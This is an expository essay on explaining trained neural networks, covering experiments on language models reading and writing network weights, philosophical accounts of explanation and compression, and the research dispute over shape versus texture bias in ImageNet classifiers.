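# Explaining trained neural networks by the methods of empirical science: observation, generalisation and hypothesis testing

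## What is left to explain when every weight of a network is known?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, and a computer finds good values for them by working through examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, play board games and, in the form of large language models, write text. The people who build a network choose its general design and the examples, but they do not choose how the trained network does its job and usually cannot explain it afterwards. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how trained networks work.

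The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero, so that a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. The weights are the same for every input, while the activations change. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input itself (the brightness of each pixel, say), and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before. The last layer's numbers are the output, perhaps one score for "cat" and one for "dog".

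Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers and combines its errors into a single number, the loss. It then calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. After thousands of these steps, errors become rare on the training examples and may also be rare on new data.

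Most large language models are transformers, which have one further component, the attention head. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of activations for each. An attention head moves information from one token's list to another's. For every token, it computes three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, giving each key a score. It then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one and mixes the values in those proportions. One head might in this way carry a name from the start of a sentence to the place where the name has to appear again. Weights determine how the head computes the queries, keys and values.

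Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a small network of about 125,000 parameters (weights and constants together) on 18,728 photographs of cats and dogs, each 32 pixels square. The network has three stages that scan the picture for local patterns, then a layer of 78 units, then the output. Its parameters all fit in a text file, and it labels about 88% of unseen photographs correctly.

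One way to avoid the difficulty of explaining trained networks is to use only models that people can follow from the start, such as short decision trees. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats the split between models interpretable by design and attempts to interpret a "black box" as central to the field. Interpreting a black box is called post hoc explanation, because researchers explain the network after training, without changing how it was built. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for explanations that merely correlate with a network's behaviour, and classes the search for causal mechanisms inside the network separately. Both are post hoc in the wider sense.

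### A complete description that explains little

Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a neural network's weights and architecture (the plan of layers and connections) fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. With enough patience, a person could therefore calculate the cat-and-dog network's scores for a photograph by hand. But if asked why the network classified that photograph as a dog, they could only point to the arithmetic.

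Lillicrap and Kording (2019) put the puzzle to neuroscientists in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they understood how it worked. Researchers could already visualise parts of networks, remove units and look for inputs that caused errors, but Lillicrap and Kording thought that none of this provided a good understanding of the leading systems of the day.

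Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network is hard to understand when its task can't be compressed into a few rules. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough never to lose one. For Go there is no known compact way to value a position. They suppose that the rules of good Go have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the rest would still hold a lot of information about how to play better. Object recognition looks similar to them, because the world is full of facts that follow from no principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and the people holding them are often children or clowns. A network that recognises balloons has to store facts like these, and so would any description that performed as well. They also had some evidence from distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Distillation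 had not readily reduced classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of natural images, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand the smaller networks either.

Trained networks may have no equivalent of temperature and pressure, which predict a gas's behaviour very well without anyone tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording point out, speaking of brains, that atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each nerve cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that a compact description of a network trained on a complex task may not exist, and that researchers might even look for a proof of this. They recommend studying learning instead of its product. They also allow that somebody might one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, which would be successful if programmers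 could use it to write a powerful network directly, with no training.

The argument counts against a short text that could replace the whole network without losing performance. It is much weaker against a short, true account of one thing the network does, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that a lossy model of human eye movements might be useful for prediction. The premise about Go is also based on what people had failed to find by 2019, which does not prove that it is impossible to find.

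### Attempts to read the weights directly

The claim that nobody can read a network's weights now needs qualifying. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, was given the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, and named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that the inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that three lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap from which a person could guess most of the games in the test. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that, in the same experiments, Astra failed all four times it was asked to pick out a sycophantic language model from weights alone. It chose correctly in three pairs out of three after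 the researchers let it see attention patterns on texts it had selected. Three correct choices out of three would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that seeing how the network processed text helped Astra.

Ahmed's experiment comes closest to the cat and the dog. He gave every number in his networks to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, without tools or class names. For the network described above, the model correctly guessed cats and dogs, at 35% confidence, but said that the weights did not establish the answer. It based the guess partly on a sample of 10 of the 78 units, in which the evidence for the classes fell steadily from the top of the picture to the bottom, as it might with heads and ears. When Ahmed recomputed the figure over all 78 units, the evidence peaked in the second row rather than falling steadily.

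A second test separates arithmetic from meaning more clearly. Ahmed took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and reordered its outputs so that the vehicles were in unfamiliar positions. Claude found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them by their positions in the standard list, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. These tests are mostly single runs of one model, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Still, the results fit the old puzzle well. Claude could find local facts about the numbers, but it connected them to cats, dogs or lorries largely by relying on what it remembered about popular datasets.

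Writing weights has gone better than reading them, which matters because writing was the test that Lillicrap and Kording set. By Maier's account, Astra wrote, without any training, a Breakout network that scored 517.4 points, against 25.3 for one trained in the usual way. It also wrote a network for Go on a small 9×9 board that won 70 to 79% of its games against a trained network of the same size, when the researchers allowed Astra 50 trial runs of the network. But Astra first designed a program (for Breakout, work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then compiled it into weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as "programs in network form" and reports that in 21 written networks for language tasks, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero. The intermediate language therefore exists for tasks whose rules somebody can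 state, but nobody has such rules for telling cats from dogs.

### A formal object studied by experiment

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science". Natural sciences such as biology explain physical phenomena by hypothesis and experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra deduce theorems about abstract structures. A trained network is an abstract structure, a deterministic function, but the people who study it mostly observe it, form conjectures and try to refute them rather than prove theorems. Unlike biologists, they can make exact measurements, repeat every experiment perfectly and set any activation to any value at any moment. Physicists look for mathematics to describe what their experiments show, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and experiment to understand it.

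Anyone who knows every weight of a network can write down every step of its computation on a given input, such as a photograph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that the input yields the output, and it is available for every network and every input, but it is useless for most purposes because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They instead want an account in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Features are generally not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

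Another, simpler reason is that the weights let us calculate the network's output exactly, but only for one input at a time, and there are too many inputs to check them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which makes about 10^7398 different images. To learn what the cat-and-dog network does with cats in general, we must either deduce it from the weights, which is hard, or test a sample and generalise, at the risk of being wrong about the rest.

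### Three meanings of "function"

The word "function" causes much confusion in this area. In mathematics, a function is a mapping, and the cat-and-dog network is a function from images to pairs of scores. The weights define this input-output function exactly.

In biology, a part's function is its role in a larger system. Williams and colleagues borrow from philosophers of science the idea that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A part's function is what it contributes to that organisation. For example, one unit in a network might respond to pointed ears and raise the score for "cat". According to Williams and colleagues, the parts an engineer would list, such as neurons, single weights and attention heads, often have no such clear role, so researchers look for other ways to divide up a network.

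The third sense is purpose. The heart exists to pump blood, and the network exists to sort pictures of pets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations by purpose "telic" and distinguish them from causal ones, since knowing what the heart is for does not explain how its valves work. Unlike the mathematical sense, purpose lets us call an output a mistake. When the network scores a spaniel as a cat, that score is part of the mapping, so it is an error only relative to what the network is for.

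### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system needs to be analysed at three levels. A program that sorts lists of numbers is a simple example.

| Level | Question | Sorting program | Cat-and-dog network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why that one? | Put a list in ascending order, so that people can find things in it | Separate cats from dogs in photographs |
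| Algorithmic | What representations and steps lead to the solution? | Merge sort: halve the list, sort each half, merge them | Open |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Instructions on a particular chip | Weights, units and matrix multiplications, also on a chip |

The levels are partly independent. Insertion sort, which inserts each item into place in turn, returns the same result as merge sort for every list. On a list of 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort needs 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 9,000. So the mapping does not determine the algorithm. The algorithm does not determine the implementation either, since both a clerk with index cards and a chip can carry out merge sort.

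Someone who has all the weights has the implementation level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places weights and units at this level, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider formal knowledge of it essentially complete. The weights reveal only part of the computational level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) asks of this level, "What is the function of a neural system?", which combines two of the senses above, mapping and purpose. The weights determine the mapping. The makers know the purpose because they chose the training task, but a stranger with the text file would have to discover that it had anything to do with pets.

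Knowing what task a network was trained on lets one predict quite a lot about its behaviour without examining its internals. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The computational level supports this prediction but does not explain how the model counted.

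This leaves the algorithmic level to explain. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that, without some interpretation, one can only call the network's lists of activations its representations and its complete run from input to output its algorithm. That answer is always available, but it is trivial because it only restates the implementation. Ku and colleagues warn that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, so some good explanations may span both.

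The comparison with sorting breaks down at an important point. A programmer wrote the short text behind a sorting program's machine instructions, and a patient reader of the instructions can hope to recover it, but nobody wrote such a text for the cat-and-dog network. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that one exists for networks trained on complex tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that most of what matters in such systems is within human understanding, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They treat the whole search for mechanisms as depending on this principle, but give no argument that it is true.

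## What is a descriptive generalisation about a network, and when does it explain?

A descriptive generalisation is a short statement about what a trained network, or some part of it, does over a stated range of inputs. "The cat-and-dog network labels very dark pictures as cats" would be one, if it were true. "This unit has a high activation whenever the picture contains a pointed ear" is one about a part. People can make such statements even if nobody can put the whole network into words.

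Engineers also say that a network "generalises" when it does well on inputs it was not trained on. This is separate from how well a generalisation describes the network. For example, a network that answers "dog" to every input fails on new data, but it can be described perfectly in one sentence.

### Behaviour as a rule that predicts outputs

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, formalised the idea for generative models, which produce text or pictures instead of choosing a label. Researchers had plenty of benchmarks (standard tests that score performance), but Holtzman and his colleagues thought the field lacked descriptions of what the models did to get their scores. For example, a model that summarises news articles has to copy unfamiliar names from them, but a summarisation score does not show whether it does.

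They treat the model as a function M that takes an input x, from a set X of possible inputs, together with some randomness, and returns an output. A behaviour is another function,

B: X → F,

which takes the same inputs but returns only some aspect of the output, from a set F. If the model draws pictures from written prompts, B(x) might be the probability that the picture for prompt x contains at least one dog. If it writes text, B(x) might be a yes-or-no prediction of whether it will get stuck repeating itself. In everyday speech a model's behaviour is whatever it does. Here it is a rule for predicting what the model does, so a behaviour in this sense can be wrong.

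Holtzman and colleagues measure how much a rule reveals by its mutual information with the output:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B).

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The rule's value is the uncertainty about the output before one knows the rule's prediction, minus the uncertainty afterwards.

Both terms depend on which inputs occur and how often. A rule about ears might be very useful on photographs of pets and useless on the set of all possible images, nearly all of which look like coloured noise. Holtzman and colleagues call an even weighting of every possible input the "mechanistic distribution". They expect rules in human terms to do badly on it, because such rules would also have to work for long strings of gibberish. A descriptive generalisation therefore needs to state the range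 of inputs it covers.

Mutual information alone has an absurd winner. If the model involves no randomness, the most informative B is M itself: run the model and read off the output. Holtzman and colleagues call this a "degenerate behavior", and they add a charge for length. The charge comes from the minimum description length principle, a statistical version of Occam's razor. The best behaviour is now the one that makes

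|C(B)| + α H(M | B)

as small as possible. Here |C(B)| is the number of bits it takes to write the rule in some agreed code C, and α sets how heavily the remaining uncertainty counts. In words, add the length of the rule to a weighted measure of what it leaves unexplained.

### A model with 1,024 answers

Suppose that a model answers yes or no to each of 1,024 equally likely inputs, 512 each way. Without a rule, each answer carries one bit. Somebody then finds a rule that takes 20 bits to write down, which is enough to pick one rule from an agreed list of about a million. It is right for 90% of the yes answers and 90% of the no answers. The uncertainty left for each input is

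H(M | B) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the rule saves about 0.53 bits. It is right nine times in ten and still removes only about half of the uncertainty, because its user doesn't know which tenth is wrong.

With α = 1,024, each input counts once. The total is then the length of a message containing the rule and the corrections to it. A reader could recover every answer from this message.

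| Description | Rule (bits) | Remainder (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The 20-bit rule | 20 | about 480 | about 500 |
| Full lookup table | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |

The lookup table predicts every answer but saves no bits, because it only moves the answers from one column to the other. In that sense, copying the model explains nothing. The 20-bit rule saves about 524 bits, and this saving is also evidence that the rule describes a real regularity. If the answers had been coin tosses, the chance that any of a million rules fixed in advance would fit them this well would be less than one in 2⁵²⁰.

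But which description is best depends on α. The 20-bit rule is the best of the three for any whole-number α from 38 to 2,140. Below that range it explains too little to justify its 20 bits, and above it the lookup table is better. This causes trouble with real networks, because copying a network's parameters takes fewer bits than listing its answers. At 32 bits each, the cat-and-dog network's 125,000 parameters take about 4 million bits to copy, and the copy leaves nothing unexplained. Once α passes about 8.5 million, the copy has a lower total than a short rule that leaves 0.47 bits per picture unexplained, and there are vastly more possible pictures than that.

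The penalty for length rules out the lookup table, but it may not rule out a copy of the weights, which already work as a compressed lookup table. Holtzman and colleagues also ask that a behaviour point to regularities and help people form new hypotheses. That seems right, but the formula doesn't include it.

### Deducing the answer from a law

Suppose that the 20-bit rule is true. Does it explain the model's answers, or does it only describe them? Most discussions of scientific explanation start from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*. On their account, often called the covering-law account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions:

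L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
Therefore E (a description of the event).

Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The conditions include the glass tube, the mercury and the hot water. The laws are that heat expands both materials, mercury much more than glass, and that heat reaches the glass first. They set four requirements for an explanation: the description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must depend on the laws, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and the premises must be true. An explanation that meets these requirements could also have served as a prediction if someone had worked it out before the event.

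A descriptive generalisation can take the place of the law L. If a network labels every picture with a certain property as a dog, and this picture has the property, it follows that the network labels this picture as a dog. If the rule holds for only 90% of such pictures, the label doesn't follow, because this picture might be an exception. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) deals separately with statistical explanations, whose premises make the event probable but don't guarantee it.

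The account helps identify explanations that leave out the law. In *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Holmberg (2022) showed ten people pictures with a network's labels, and maps highlighting the parts of each picture that mattered most to the label. The network had labelled a somewhat blurred Komodo dragon as a kind of snake, with 24% confidence, and the maps drew attention to the shape of the tail. Hempel and Oppenheim would group "because of the tail" with "the car turned over because a tyre blew", from which nobody could have predicted the accident. The tail explanation lacks a general statement, perhaps that tails of this shape raise the score for snakes, which somebody would have to test on other pictures.

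Holmberg draws a broader conclusion, that a neural network can't produce a scientifically valid explanation, because it learns from examples and not from a theory, and he finds no law from which to deduce its answers. This may well be true of the network as a source of theories about snakes, but there could still be laws about the network itself, which researchers can propose and refute by running it. Whether they will find many is less clear. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes research on the mechanisms of trained networks as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on "simple governing laws".

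Another question is which generalisations count as laws. Every coin in someone's pocket today may be silver, but this doesn't explain why any of them is silver. A rule about a network has a better claim to be a law, because it also covers pictures that nobody has shown the network yet, so anyone can test it on new ones. But it may hold only for one set of weights, and fail if someone retrains the network from a different random start.

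### The flagpole and the sofa

Philosophers no longer accept the covering-law account as adequate, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, notes that they haven't agreed on a successor. A flagpole shows one reason. When the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s, and

h = s tan θ.

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the length of the shadow. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same fact about light, and this deduction meets all four requirements too. Nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres high.

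Rules about networks have the same weakness. For example, a sofa might appear in 90% of the photographs that a network labels as cats and in 10% of those it labels as dogs, because cats lie on sofas. If the two labels are equally common, the rule "cat if there is a sofa" would save 0.53 bits per picture, the same as the 20-bit rule above, even if the network responded only to ears. Mutual information is symmetric, I(M; B) = I(B; M), so it can't show which variable depends on the other, or whether both depend on a third. Testing whether the sofa matters requires removing it from the pictures and running the network again.

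If the label does change with the sofa, the rule names something that the label depends on, so it seems reasonable to say that the rule explains individual labels, at least for some questions. Räz points out that why-questions often include an unstated contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not somebody else, or why the apple and not the pie. A tested rule about sofas explains why a photograph was labelled "cat" instead of "dog", but not why the network's labels depend on sofas at all.

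Hempel and Oppenheim would answer that question with a wider law. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year, T, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, r. Newton's laws explain why. For a circular orbit, the pull of gravity, GMm/r², has to equal the force that keeps the planet on its circle, 4π²mr/T², which gives

T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

This is Kepler's rule, and its constant now depends on M, the mass of the sun. The formula also works for Jupiter's moons if M is Jupiter's mass instead.

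Something similar is possible for networks, on a modest scale. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would write a summary if the prompt was an article followed by "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read"). This fits a wider rule that patterns in the training text reappear in the output, since people on the web often write "TL;DR" before a summary. Holtzman and colleagues call this shared behaviour, and they also list exceptions. Many large translation models sometimes returned an empty translation, which did not seem to come directly from the training data. The models' long stories also lacked the consistency that stories in the training data kept over many pages. The wider rule explains something about "TL;DR", but exceptions like these make it much weaker than Newton's.

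### Models that only save the phenomena

We can also explain why a rule holds by looking at what produces the outputs. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes phenomenal models, which capture what a system does, from explanatory models, which also describe the mechanism responsible. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, use this distinction to ask whether language models explain human language. A model is explanatory if its parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism and its dependencies correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets accurately by adding circles to circles, but it is not explanatory because nothing in the sky corresponds to the circles.

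By this test, B is always a phenomenal model, however accurate, because it relates inputs to an aspect of the output without describing what happens in between. Craver's standard is stricter than Hempel and Oppenheim's. Hempel and Oppenheim would count a deduction from the law of refraction as an explanation of why an oar looks bent where it enters the water. The wave theory of light would then explain the law. For Craver, the law of refraction only describes how light bends.

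The disagreement is partly about a word, but it also matters in practice. A rule about inputs and outputs can predict what a network will do with a new picture, but not what will happen if somebody removes a unit or edits a weight. A correct account of the mechanism can predict the effects of such changes. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, wants researchers to explain deep learning systems mechanistically, through their functional organisation.

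Suzuki and Sugawara also allow for a weaker kind of explanation, which shows how a phenomenon could come about. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of token sit on a grid, and a token moves only if less than a modest share of its neighbours, such as a third, are of its own kind. Segregated neighbourhoods still form. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't show how any real city became segregated. In the same way, a short hand-written program that reproduced a network's answers would show that nothing more complicated is needed to produce them, though the network might work differently.

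Not everyone thinks a phenomenal model is second best. Constructive empiricists hold that science needs to get only the observable facts right. Suzuki and Sugawara report that some linguists, among them Ambridge and Blything, regard language models as better theories of language than the traditional ones because they predict people's judgements better. If accurate prediction were enough, the best theory of a network would be a second copy of it, which is the degenerate case again. The linguists could fairly reply that a language model is at least a different object from a person and much easier to experiment on, whereas a copy of a network has no such advantage over the original.

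A statement about the inside of a network may also be only a description. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, says the search for mechanisms separates science from description, but finds that most of this research "remains fundamentally descriptive". One of its examples is selectivity, the tendency of some units to respond mainly to one class of image. The units did respond this way, but researchers later found that selectivity was a leftover from early training, and it gave them no workable method for interpreting networks that perform well.

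### Compression and the zip file

The formula with α rewards short rules, and some philosophers think that shortness has a deeper connection with understanding. According to Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He tells of a fellow student who memorised a whole logic proof before an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A trained logician can rebuild the proof from a few main points and some general methods. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, applies the same idea to language models. He calls explanations "a form of compression" and says that a map is useless if it reproduces the territory atom by atom.

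An obvious objection is that a zip file compresses a text without explaining it. A zip program shortens the text largely by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. This loses no information, but whoever has the file understands the text no better. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols and a quick rule for those symbols saves memory without adding understanding. He answers that understanding is a state of persons, so what matters is whether a person could use the compressed version to reconstruct the information.

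This excludes the zip file and the 4-million-bit copy of the cat-and-dog network, since nobody can run that copy in their head. But the exclusions now depend mostly on usability, and the sofa rule is very usable. Wilkenfeld can still exclude the sofa rule, because he requires information of a kind that is useful in the context, and sometimes the useful kind is causal. In that case the causal facts determine which rules count, and compression only ranks the rules that remain.

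Compression isn't obviously necessary either. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows why he is late when he tells her a meeting ran long, though that explanation isn't compressed. He agrees that she understands something, but thinks his spouse, who has sat through such meetings, understands more. That is plausible, and it makes compression a measure of how much an explanation covers. A single fact about one photograph ("the owner's thumb covered the ears") can still explain why a network got it wrong.

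*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) requires more of a good short description. The description should screen off the microscopic details, meaning that someone who has it gains nothing essential for prediction by also learning the details. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics because the classical description does this. The 20-bit rule fails this requirement, since anyone with the model's weights could determine the remaining 0.47 bits.

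### Four ways to sort explanations

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts researchers' explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience and applies the scheme to in-context learning and grokking. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to succeed on new ones. The paper also uses the scheme to set out what a more mature science of language models would require.

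Descriptive generalisations can appear almost anywhere in such a scheme, but the usual kind has a fairly definite place. An example is the statement that a certain language model copies unfamiliar names from its prompt.

| Axis | The statement about copying | What a fuller explanation might add |
|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | The outputs of the whole model | The attention heads that move the name |
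| Mode of analysis | Comparing outputs across prompts | Changing activations inside the model |
| Temporal scope | The finished model | When and why copying arose in training |
| Scope of generalisation | One model, a stated range of prompts | Other prompts and other models |

The level axis resembles Marr's three levels, though it need not divide things in the same way. As for the mode of analysis, a statement about outputs can rest on experiment as well as observation. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defends "prompt science", in which researchers deliberately change a model's ordinary inputs and measure how the outputs change. It distinguishes this from prompt engineering, the search for the wording that works best. The sofa test would be the same sort of experiment, with pictures in place of prompts.

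Research so far covers the axes unevenly. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on what language models know about syntax, classified 140 mechanistic papers by whether they observed or intervened, by the stage of training they studied and by the size of the parts they examined. Studies of fully trained models at a global level were clearly the most common, although a fair number followed models through training. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott (2026) argues for more studies that follow models through training.

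*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) orders claims by scope, from a single fitted model to the observed sample, the population from which the sample came, and the causal mechanism. Each step needs stronger evidence. If the 1,024 inputs are all that the model will ever receive, the 90% figure is simply a fact. If they are a sample from a million, the rule has to be checked on inputs that weren't used to find it. Even a rule that holds across the whole million could reflect a correlation with sofas rather than the causal mechanism.

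## How far can a network be explained from its inputs and outputs alone?

The rule about sofas was invented, but researchers have argued for years over a real rule of the same kind, that image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape. Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which, like the cat-and-dog network, scan a picture for small local patterns and combine them layer by layer. Experimenters can test the rule without looking inside the network, by choosing pictures and recording the labels it gives them. The history of this rule therefore gives a fair idea of how much evidence from inputs and outputs can settle.

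### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape or by surface patterns such as fur. The usual view at the time was that they rely on shape, assembling edges into parts and parts into objects. The first tests used silhouettes and line drawings, on which CNNs did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because the texture was missing.

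They therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. They collected 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly. They then used a technique called style transfer to redraw objects with the surface patterns of textures, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave "tabby cat" 71% for the original photograph and "Indian elephant" 64% for the hybrid.

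There were 1,280 pictures, of which 80 combined a shape and a texture from the same category and didn't count. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score was

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of answers that named the shape's category and nₜ the number that named the texture's. Answers that named neither dropped out.

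| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People might have taken "what do you see?" as a question about shape, so Geirhos and colleagues asked ten others to ignore the shapes and name the textures. Even these participants mostly failed. In another control, they cut silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, an early sign that its size depended on how the pictures were made.

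Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the bias came from the design of CNNs. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, so the rule that CNNs prefer texture holds at most for CNNs trained on ordinary photographs. They also had evidence that photographs have this effect because a network can classify many of them without using whole shapes. A network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that randomly cropping the training pictures increased the texture bias, while blur, noise and colour distortion reduced it.

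### Removing one cue at a time

A network might classify by texture whenever texture and shape disagree, and still perform well when the texture is missing. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the hybrid pictures measure only which cue the network follows when the two conflict, while "rely" suggests that the network needs the cue. They also found faults in the pictures. The transferred textures included colours and bits of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's category took up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

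Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in the same 16 categories and measured how much accuracy was left. To remove global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges removed texture, and converting the pictures to grey removed colour. Twenty people did the same task, with written category names in place of icons, and no one saw the same photograph twice.

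| Accuracy kept after removing: | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and a vision transformer applies the transformer design to patches of a picture. The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture but very badly without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. When they trained the same architecture on other kinds of image, networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour. Anyone stating a rule about what image classifiers rely on therefore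 has to specify the kind of image.

But the experiment suppressed shape more than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that needed both cues equally would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) corrects for this by comparing a blur with a distortion of shape at settings that remove similar amounts of information about categories. At these matched settings, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which again suggests that they rely more on texture.

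The matched comparison removes the reason for rejecting the original rule, but it is not clear evidence for the rule, because a blur also softens outlines. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a typical blur left only about two thirds of the shape intact.

### What the score leaves out

The shape-bias score does not measure how well a network recognises shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising shapes.

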